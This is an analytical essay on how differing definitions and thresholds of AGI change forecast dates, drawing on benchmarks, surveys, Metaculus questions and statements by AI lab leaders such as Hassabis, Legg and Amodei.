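AI can make a large difference to one team well before it affects national statistics. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a machine-learning program run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Nationally, however, if AI halved the time needed for a tenth of all work and half of companies used it, it would save only 2.5% of total hours. Spread over five years, that is half a percentage point a year, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary fluctuation.

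Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption applies here too, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread. AI is also changing faster than companies can adapt to it. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026 and scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 on the Remote Labor Index. Goldman's layoff count stops in October, before this release, and most of the decisions behind it involved much weaker models.

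High scores can also exaggerate what an employer gains, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues give a simple formula for the time this takes:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

*M* is the time the model needs, *R* is the time an expert takes to review the result, *w* is the chance that the result is good enough, and *H* is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a person, so *M* was under five minutes. But *w* was 39%, so the total came to about 360 minutes, 1.12 times as fast as having the expert do everything. Even if GPT-5 had never failed, the process would have been only about 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still have spent 109 minutes on each review.

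Employers could save more by checking AI's work less, but they would have to accept occasional serious mistakes. When GPT-5's work lost to a professional's, other experts often found it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning the work could do something like insult a customer or give a patient the wrong diagnosis. One such mistake can wipe out the savings from dozens of successful tasks.

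If AI improves gradually across many kinds of work, companies will have time to learn where they can check its work less. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found mostly this pattern in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI on text-based tasks. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen less smoothly, jumping from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of the same model. The index's projects are mostly visual, so both findings could be right, and designers might have less warning than people who write reports.

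## How the choice of standard moves the date

Claude Fable 5.2 completes 41.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index well enough to satisfy a client, but forecasters have no agreed pass mark for AGI. One might accept 50% and another might insist on 99%. Even if they agree about how fast AI is improving, their dates could be more than a year apart. The gap can be much wider when they also use different tests.

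### One set of beliefs, several dates

If *M_D*(*t*) is the top AI score by time *t* on the measure for a standard *D*, and *T_D* is its threshold, the date for that standard is

*t_D* = the earliest *t* at which *M_D*(*t*) ≥ *T_D*

Changing the standard changes the measure, the threshold or both, so the same beliefs about progress give a different date for each standard. Future scores are uncertain, so a careful forecaster gives probabilities. The chance that AI meets the standard by time *t* is the chance that the measure *M_D*(*t*) has reached the threshold *T_D* by then.

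The formula works best with a fixed test. If the test changes with the job market, an AI could pass one year and fail the next, and *t_D* would mark only the first pass.

If one standard includes all of another's requirements and adds more, AI can't meet the stricter one first. Amodei's "powerful AI", for example, requires both scientific brilliance and the ability to work alone for weeks. Suppose someone gives each ability a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and treats the two as independent. The chance of having both by then is only 25%, so the chance of powerful AI reaches 50% only after 2028. The two abilities probably depend on some of the same advances, which would bring the chance of having both closer to 50%.

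The choice of standard moves the date less when progress is faster. If a score rises steadily, doubling its speed halves the time between any two thresholds. People who expect very fast progress therefore have less reason to argue about standards. If progress is slow, the choice can move the date by decades.

### Thresholds on the Remote Labor Index

The index can show how much a threshold matters, though the calculation here is only an illustration. Mazeika and colleagues reported a top score of 2.5% in October 2025, and the top score 13 months later was 41.3%. A straight line through those percentages would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible. Log-odds avoid this problem. If *p* is the share of projects an AI completes, its log-odds are

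*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This gives −3.66 for 2.5% and −0.35 for 41.3%, a rise of about 0.255 a month. Put another way, the odds of success grew by about 29% each month. If that continued from November 2026, the number of months needed to reach a threshold *T* would be

(ln(*T* / (1 − *T*)) + 0.35) / 0.255

| Threshold | Projects out of 240 | Months from November 2026, using log-odds | Months using a straight line |
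|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 120 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 216 | 10.0 | 16.3 |
| 99% | 238 | 19.4 | 19.3 |

On a log-odds scale, moving the threshold from 50% to 99% delays the date by 18 months, from December 2026 to mid-2028. Half of that delay comes from going from 90% to 99%, which multiplies the odds by 11, as much as going from 45% to 90%.

Small gains at the bottom of the scale matter for a similar reason. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts and finds that most of his misses predicted slower progress than occurred. He had overlooked, among other things, that on a curve like this a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

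None of these dates is a prediction, because two data points aren't enough to tell which curve progress will follow. A straight line reaches 90% six months later than the log-odds method does. A single release also affects the dates considerably. Without Fable 5.2, the best score in Anthropic's November comparison would have been 21.3%, and the log-odds method would have put 99% almost 33 months away.

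Better testing conditions explain part of the rise in the score, and testers can't make that improvement twice. The remaining projects are probably harder. If a tenth of all the projects need an ability that current models lack, such as hearing whether a tune is right, the score could stay near 90% for years.

A second skilled freelancer might well fall short of a 99% threshold, since it allows only two failures in 240 projects and the original judges disagreed with each other about 6% of the time. It would be odd to require a "human-level" system to do better than that freelancer.

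### A 69-year gap between two wordings

The largest known effect of wording comes from a survey of AI researchers in autumn 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals. They asked when machines would outperform people at everything, but worded the question in two ways:

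- **All tasks.** Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 1,714 people answered this version.
- **All occupations.** For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. 774 people answered this version.

In both versions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what was feasible, whether or not employers would adopt it, and to ignore roles such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. They fitted a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

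It is hard to see how any belief about technology could justify that gap. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The date for all tasks came forward by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the change of wording made more than five times as much difference.

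Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks version asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or imagined employers actually replacing staff despite the instructions. The occupations version also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This last explanation is plausible because one such job is enough to delay the automation of *all* occupations, and respondents had just thought of one.

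Earlier respondents gave similar answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 put the automation of all tasks about 45 years away and the automation of all occupations 122 years away.

The form of the question mattered even when the definition was fixed. Half of the 2023 respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by given years, and the other half estimated the years by which it would reach given probabilities. The first group put the 50% date for all tasks 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

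The combined forecasts seem inconsistent about mathematics. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until around 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. That is three years after machines are forecast to outperform people at every task, including mathematics. Different groups answered the two questions, so chance could explain the gap, but a consistent forecaster would expect the mathematics problem to be solved first.

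AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Todd reports that this round had over 1,000 respondents and that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054, even further away than the year before.

### The two AGI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus uses lists of tests to avoid vague descriptions. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college admissions exam), and learn to explore the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its question about "general" AI has a harder Turing test and adds a robotics requirement, that the system be able to assemble a model car. According to Longterm Wiki, the system must also score highly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

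In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. The middle half of the forecast runs from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weaker standard and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the stronger one. Choosing the stronger standard moves the median date later by a little over three years, even though both questions are on the same site and have "general AI" in their titles.

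Neither list matches the discovery standard or the work standard. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the general question is too hard because robotics lags behind other abilities, so an AI could do remote jobs or help with research for some time before it could build the car. It also argues that the question is too easy because the list omits long independent projects and original scientific ideas, so a system could pass without being able to do most remote jobs.

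Details that seem minor can delay a result as well. The SAT test, for example, allows fewer than ten past papers in the training data, a condition that most models trained on the open web probably break. A system good enough to help prove the Riemann hypothesis could fail the weaker standard because of its training data. Somebody also has to run all the tests and announce the result.

Changing beliefs about progress have also moved these dates. The median for general AI was April 2033 in February 2026, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and has since come forward by about two and a half years. The date for the weaker standard was June 2028 in an earlier 2026 listing on Metaculus, and has moved by less than ten months. The gap between the two questions has shrunk from nearly five years to just over three, which is what we would expect if forecasters now think AI is improving faster.

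Forecasters can disagree even when they use the same definition of AGI. 80,000 Hours describes a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting political events, used the Metaculus definition and gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and Metaculus probably attracts people who are unusually interested in AI.

### Several milestones from the same forecasters

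The Forecasting Research Institute's regular LEAP panel asks the same experts about several milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's results from April and May. The panel's definition of AGI is a demanding version of the work standard. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

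The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median date, assuming they did agree by then, was 2050. Without that assumption, combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and an even chance only in the late 2050s. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional date of 2047.

The same experts expected that by 2030 AI would succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. Moving from that standard to the panel's definition of AGI therefore adds about 20 years. Some of that gap reflects a belief that other jobs are harder to automate than software. But the word "every" in the definition would push the date back even if most jobs were easy to automate, because one difficult occupation is enough to delay it. The threshold is also easy to misstate. A footnote in the institute's article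 describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" at most non-physical work, which is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out another problem with one of the panel's questions. It asked what share of panellists would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and thinks everyone would recognise it if it happened. For that person, the most likely share is 0%, but the average is 30%. Either is a sensible answer, but only the average matches the probability. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for a probability directly, although it still measures when a majority will *agree* that AGI exists.

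The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by what an AI company would do. An automated coder exists when the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's version of AGI, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

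The company's choice clearly defines the coding milestone, but forecasters can't tell from it which score to look for. In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the date in three ways, using METR's time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. The group admits that there may be no finite time horizon long enough to count. It prefers the speed-up, which its member Daniel Kokotajlo put at 2 times. He thought the part above 1 was doubling every five months and that an automated coder would need a speed-up of 20 times, which implies a wait of about 21 months. The group's full model uses 32 times as its central estimate, which would extend the wait to about 25 months. At that growth rate, raising the threshold by 60% adds less than four months.

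All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the main numbers for all three using his own judgement.

The group's forecasts changed sharply that autumn, although its definitions stayed the same. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that every member of the team now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish member, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate. The team's methods gave arrival dates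 ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Machines better at all tasks | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Autumn 2023 | Machines better at all occupations | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027 |
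| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 50% by 2030 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

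The AI Futures Project puts its milestones close together because it expects AI researchers to speed up the rest of AI development and assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress. Its definition of AGI requires more ability than the LEAP panel's, comparing AI with the best experts instead of the 90th percentile, but its date is decades earlier. LEAP's conditions about cost and agreement could account for a few years of the difference, and its experts answered six months earlier. Most of the gap must come from beliefs about how fast AI will improve.

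### Whether the work standard comes first

Whether AI has to be able to do ordinary jobs before it counts as AGI depends on the definition. Hassabis's AGI must have every human cognitive ability, so it can't arrive before AI can do ordinary cognitive work. The Einstein test alone doesn't require an AI to handle payroll, so an AI might pass it before it can do ordinary jobs. That order may seem unnatural because millions of people can do those jobs and very few make great discoveries, but an ability that is rare in people may still be easy for a machine.

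Researchers in 2023 mostly expected AI to make scientific discoveries late. They thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to wire a new house, 22 to prove theorems good enough for top journals, and 27 to solve a famous open problem. When Grace and colleagues asked for a job likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

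The forecast dates for mathematics were far too late. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was solved in November 2026 with a great deal of help from Claude. In autumn 2025, experts on the LEAP panel had given a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of these problems by 2027, and 20% by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Many of the doubters thought the problems needed deep new concepts that current AI couldn't produce. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls his estimate "woefully off".

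Forecasts about office work have been much more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Early in 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

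AI can be capable before it has large economic effects, because firms take time to change. One Forecasting Research Institute interviewee compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, though he was talking about self-driving cars. Revenue suggests that customers already find AI useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd says they had reached $100 billion by July.

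Whether AI met the discovery standard before the work standard depends on how work is measured. GPT-5.2 Pro beat professionals outright in 60% of GDPval comparisons by February 2026, months before AI had solved any Millennium problem. Someone who accepts that benchmark and a 50% threshold can say the work standard was met first. But the best AI was still below 50% on the Remote Labor Index when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The index is the better guide because its projects are closer to complete jobs. By that measure, discovery came first for one kind of discovery, solving well-defined mathematical problems.

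The comparison is still a little unfair to AI's office work, because people remember the best mathematical results out of a huge number of attempts, while a work benchmark counts every failure. An employer also needs good work nearly every day, whereas a single success may be enough to meet a discovery standard.

The public also seems to distinguish between the two standards. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current job by then. Among staff at Anthropic, which ran the survey, the corresponding figures were 91% and just over half. Some of the difference may be pride, since people know the awkward parts of their own jobs better than those of a scientist's. But the questions also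 set very different thresholds, since one concerned a single discovery by any AI and the other concerned most of a particular job.

### Checking, goals and experiments

Easy checking helps explain why AI progressed so fast in mathematics. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is over 99%, and a program such as Lean can identify it. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find about five correct proofs among thousands of wrong ones.

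Office work rarely has such a checker. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, finding one success among a thousand attempts would take an expert more than 1,800 hours, about a year of full-time work. An AI therefore has to be right much more often in an office before it is worth using.

A checker also helps during training, because developers can reward correct answers automatically and give a model millions of problems to practise on. In 2025, some LEAP panellists who gave high forecasts pointed out that mathematics is easy to verify. One doubter replied that training an AI to *surpass* experts requires suitable problems with a reliable reward, and thought developers hadn't managed that yet.

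The same advantage appears within paid work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts AI's performance on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on such tasks that would take a person years or even decades, and 90% of the time on those that would take hours or days. A programmer with thorough automatic tests can therefore hand over far more work to AI than one who has to read every line, even though both do the same paid job.

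A clear goal matters as well as an easy way to check the result. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement to prove, but a manager often has only a vague idea of what a good report would contain, and a client may change the brief halfway through. Success at solving conjectures is also weak evidence about when AI will pose important ones, because no program can check whether a conjecture is important.

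A finished proof can have several official dates. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof in a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute must wait at least two years after publication before it can award a prize. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed publication. Before the autumn results, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude, so the proof wouldn't count on that question even after a journal published it, but it could count under LEAP's wording, which allows substantial help.

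Experiments also slow discovery. LEAP's experts expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs by 2030 and 25% by 2040. One panellist noted that approval typically takes over ten years. An AI could propose an excellent drug in 2027 and still not meet a standard based on approved medicines until the late 2030s. AI could easily take over most office work before then, so for discoveries of this kind, AI would meet the paid-work standard first, as in the usual order.

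The Einstein test avoids that wait, but the system can't use physicists' later knowledge to check its attempts, since telling it which theories were wrong would gradually give away the answer. It would have to rely on evidence available in 1911, such as the drift in Mercury's orbit, which can rule out a bad theory. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso used an early version of general relativity to calculate the drift and got 18 arcseconds per century instead of 43.

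## How much of the gap between leaders is definitional

Shane Legg says in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that when he talks to people whose dates for AGI are far apart, he often finds that they are using different definitions. Sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen and disagrees only about what to call AGI.

We can see how much the definition matters by comparing the dates one person gives for AGI under two definitions. If two people give different dates under the same definition, the gap shows how much their beliefs about progress differ.

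### Splitting a gap in two

Suppose two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, expect AI to meet the work and discovery standards in these years:

| | Work standard | Discovery standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2027 | 2030 |
| Ben | 2028 | 2029 |

Anna defines AGI by the work standard, so her public forecast is 2027. Ben defines it by the discovery standard, and his forecast is 2029. To find out why they are two years apart, we can change the definition and the beliefs one at a time.

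If we start with Anna's beliefs, changing the definition from work to discovery adds three years (2027 to 2030). Changing from her beliefs to Ben's then takes one year off (2030 to 2029). But if we use Ben's beliefs to measure the effect of the definition, it adds only one year (2028 to 2029), and the other year comes from his later date for the work standard. Writing *t_P*(*D*) for the year in which person *P* expects AI to meet standard *D*, the two ways of splitting the gap are:

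*t_B*(discovery) − *t_A*(work)

= [*t_A*(discovery) − *t_A*(work)] + [*t_B*(discovery) − *t_A*(discovery)] = 3 − 1

= [*t_B*(discovery) − *t_B*(work)] + [*t_B*(work) − *t_A*(work)] = 1 + 1

Both answers are correct. The definition explains either half the gap or one and a half times the gap, depending on whose beliefs we use. Economists have the same problem when they split a pay gap between two groups into differences in qualifications and differences in how employers reward them. Averaging the two answers is one compromise, and here it gives two years for definition and nothing for belief. The zero would be misleading, because Anna and Ben disagree by a year about each standard, but in opposite directions.

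The percentage of a gap between two leaders that is definitional depends on whose beliefs we use to calculate it. The full calculation also needs four dates, one from each leader under each definition, and most leaders publish only one.

If one leader's definition of AGI requires everything in another's and more, but that leader gives the earlier date, the definitions can't explain the gap. If both leaders used the same definition, their dates would be at least as far apart.

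### Hassabis's forecasts since January 2025

Hassabis has used almost the same words for AGI throughout this period. In an earlier interview with Kantrowitz he described his view of it as consistent, and in February 2026 he said his definition had "never changed", according to Asia Business Daily. In September he, Legg and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their opening essay used the same definition. Changes in his forecast should therefore mostly reflect changes in what he believes.

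Hassabis's recorded estimates of the time left until AGI don't show the steady shortening that some of October's coverage described. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, he had long said five to ten years, moved to three to five early in 2026, and then to two to three. But *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes him as saying "probably three to five years away" in January 2025, and a year later he mentioned "five to 10 years" at Davos, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The table adds his answers from an April podcast transcribed by Versolexis and from other appearances, and converts them all into calendar dates.

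| When | What he said | Calendar dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | January 2028 to January 2030 | *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* |
| January 2026 | Still on about the same timeline as his earlier 50% by the end of the decade; also "five to 10 years" | 50% by about the end of 2030; January 2031 to January 2036 | World Economic Forum |
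| February 2026 | Very likely some time after 2030 | After 2030 | Asia Business Daily |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By April 2031 | Versolexis |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | McDowell |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Kanchwala |

The October forecast lies entirely within the range he gave in January 2025, so he hasn't brought AGI forward compared with that statement. The number of years has fallen because time has passed. But the October forecast is at least a year earlier than his forecasts from the first half of 2026.

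Demis Hassabis gave two answers at Davos that don't fit together well. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reported that he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, while heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported "five to 10 years" from another interview he gave there. The first answer puts half the probability before the second range begins. Readers of both reports could easily have thought he had changed his mind. Some of the apparent gap between leaders probably comes from loose answers like these rather than from different definitions or beliefs about progress.

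Hassabis said in April that his estimate hadn't really changed since 2010, when he and Legg founded DeepMind and expected AGI to take about 20 years. On that account, his October forecast moved that original date forward by only a year or two.

The same words can describe different thresholds for AGI. At Davos, Hassabis said he also counts working robotics as part of AGI, whereas the October reports mention only cognitive abilities. Dropping robotics would bring his date forward even if he expected the same progress. There is no sign that he has dropped it, but he has never published a list of requirements to check against.

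### Legg's two definitions

Legg gives one date for minimal AGI, which is his typical-person standard, and a later one for full AGI. In December 2025 he guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, with a range of one to five. Full AGI would follow three to six years after that, according to The Decoder. The two-year guess puts minimal AGI in late 2027 and full AGI between late 2030 and late 2033. For Legg, then, the choice of definition moves the date by three to six years.

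Full AGI is very close to what Hassabis means by AGI, so we can also compare his forecast with Legg's under one definition. Less than six weeks after Legg's interview, Hassabis stood by his forecast of a 50% chance by the end of the decade. Legg's best-known date, late 2027, was three years earlier than Hassabis's, the end of 2030. On the shared definition, Legg's date was the same as Hassabis's or up to three years later. If we use Legg's beliefs, the difference in definition therefore explains the whole gap and possibly more. We can't repeat the calculation with Hassabis's beliefs because none of his forecasts in the table gives a date for minimal AGI.

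Legg is right about this case. He was at least as cautious as his DeepMind co-founder Hassabis about AI matching the full range of human thought, although the two headline dates alone made him look more optimistic.

Legg has also kept to one date for more than a decade. He first gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 on his blog in 2011 and repeated it in 2023, according to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. In November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI *before* 2028 at 65%, a provisional figure reported by Digg.

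Legg's forecast has changed more than his repeated 50% suggests. Suppose he had spread that 50% evenly over the 18 years from 2011 to the end of 2028. By the end of 2025, 15 of those years had passed without AGI, leaving about 8 percentage points for the last three years and 50 for everything after 2028. His chance of AGI by the end of 2028 should have fallen to 8 out of 58, or about 14%. An even spread is crude, because anyone forecasting in 2011 would have expected AGI to be more likely in later years. Still, to keep saying 50%, he must have seen evidence that AI was on course.

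Matching dates can be just as misleading as different ones. At Davos, Amodei said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or perhaps a little longer. The month before, Legg had given almost the same date for minimal AGI. But Legg expected AI to need at least three more years to cover the full human range, and being better than humans at everything is harder still. Both men could accurately be said to expect AGI by about 2028, but on Amodei's definition their forecasts were about three years apart or more.

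### OpenAI's shared charter

In September, Brockman and Altman gave different answers about whether AGI had arrived, even though they lead the same company and its charter defines AGI by paid work. Brockman thought it had, while Altman would only say that it was close or "sort of" here.

Neither man seems to have been using the charter's definition. In his interview with Stratechery, Brockman said the real question was whether a system works "the way you would expect for a real AI", meaning one that can learn from its users and adapt to what they need. A very good personal assistant could do that without outperforming people at most paid work. Altman gave no definition. Without a standard that either would commit to, we can't tell whether they disagree about what Astra can do or just differ in how much they like the word.

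In September Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived, according to Constantin, and his 65% forecast in November implies that he thinks even minimal AGI is still to come. Minimal AGI is a fairly low bar, so an unusually demanding definition doesn't explain his disagreement with Brockman. Either Brockman's bar is lower still, or they disagree about what current systems can do.

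### What Hassabis and Amodei disagreed about at Davos

On 20 January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei discussed their forecasts on stage with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. Amodei said one to two years, which meant January 2027 to January 2028, the same period he had forecast in January 2025.

Definitions explain part of the gap between Amodei and Hassabis, because Amodei's powerful AI doesn't have to have a body or come up with a theory as original as relativity. But Amodei said the difference in their timelines came down to "how fast you close the loop on coding". By closing the loop, they both meant AI building better AI without much human help. Whether that happens is a question of fact, which agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't settle.

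#### Whether AI can automate AI research

Amodei expects models that are good at coding and research to help build the next models, which will be better at both. Some engineers at Anthropic had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model produced. He thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's job from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest.

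Hassabis agreed that AI was already helping with coding and some research, but he called it "an unknown" whether the self-improvement loop could fully close. He could see it working in coding and mathematics, where results are easy to check. In messier fields, he said, "you may need AGI itself" to close the loop. If so, self-improvement in those fields would require AGI and couldn't be the way to reach it.

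Amodei accepts that AI can't speed up everything, and he mentioned chip manufacturing and the time it takes to train a model. A standard formula from computing shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If AI speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, progress is about 3.6 times as fast. If it speeds up only 50%, progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, progress would be only 5 times as fast in the first case and twice as fast in the second. Two people could therefore agree about how good AI is at coding and still give very different dates, because they disagree about how much of AI research is spent waiting for chips and training runs.

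Evidence since January supports parts of both views. In May Hassabis told Axios that the industry was seeing "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but systems don't yet improve on their own. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is what we would expect at an early stage if Amodei is right, but it doesn't show that AI can keep improving itself without people.

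#### How far experiments slow science

Hassabis's second reason for caution was that checking whether a new chemical compound works, or whether a prediction in physics is right, may require an experiment, which takes time. Amodei didn't dispute this. His path to powerful AI relies on coding and AI research, so slow laboratory work might delay a cancer cure without delaying the AI that designs it.

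Hassabis's definition of AGI includes robots and the highest level of scientific creativity, so slow hardware and experiments could delay AGI itself, whereas for Amodei they mostly delay its benefits. The two men could agree on how long a chemistry experiment takes and still disagree about whether to count that time in an AGI forecast.

AI research needs experiments too, though they run on computers. In the April podcast, Hassabis called the cloud "our workbench" and said researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale, or it may fail when added to the main system. He named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, partly for this reason. This is a better objection to Amodei's timeline than the one about chemistry, because it applies to the work Amodei expects AI to speed up.

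#### Which abilities are missing

Hassabis thought AGI might need "one or two missing ingredients". He has been fairly consistent about the candidates, which include continual learning (learning after training has finished), better memory, long-term planning, and coming up with good questions. heise online reports that he compared current AI's memory to a goldfish's. In April he put the odds that AGI would need further breakthroughs at about 50/50, but he expected today's models to remain part of it.

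At Davos, Amodei did not name any ability that current AI systems lack. When asked what to watch over the next year, he chose AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed, and added that continual learning and world models, which learn how an environment behaves, would be needed if self-improvement "doesn't sort of deliver the goods on its own". So they disagreed more about whether faster research would supply the missing abilities in time than about what those abilities are.

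Legg also regards continual learning as unsolved. He suggested that a system might first store new information in a separate memory and later train it into the main model. He thought this would require new algorithms as well as more data, but saw no fundamental obstacle. Brockman, however, told Stratechery that whether memories are stored inside the model or in notes it writes for itself is a detail. He said notes had worked "unreasonably" well.

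An experiment could largely settle this dispute, even though it sounds like one about what counts as learning. Researchers could give an AI with notes an unfamiliar job for several months and see whether it improves as much as a new employee would. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 offer a little evidence. It scored much lower when it had to rely on its notes, which counts against Brockman's enthusiasm for them. But its higher score came without any change to the model itself, which fits his broader point that memories needn't be stored in the model.

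#### How the gap has changed

In January the middle of Amodei's range was about July 2027 and Hassabis's even-odds date was the end of 2030, roughly three and a half years later. The middle of Hassabis's October range is April 2029. If Amodei has kept to his January forecast, the gap has shrunk to less than two years. Both men's definitions have stayed broadly the same, so most of that change must come from Hassabis's beliefs about progress, and the January gap can't have been due only to their definitions.

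### Whether commercial interests shape the definitions

In the Stanford conversation published by McDowell, Hassabis said some of his peers were "way too certain" and might have ulterior motives for some of their messaging, such as raising money. He had warned earlier, at Davos, against using AGI as a marketing term.

He chairs Google DeepMind, which competes directly with OpenAI and is best known for AlphaFold. A definition centred on scientific discovery serves his company's interests and lets him say that a competitor hasn't reached AGI.

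The AGI clause is the clearest evidence that money has shaped a definition of AGI, because its $100 billion threshold came from promises to investors. But a contract term doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI believed. The clause was also gone by September, so Brockman can't have been trying to limit Microsoft's rights, though he was launching a product, which may have given him another commercial motive.

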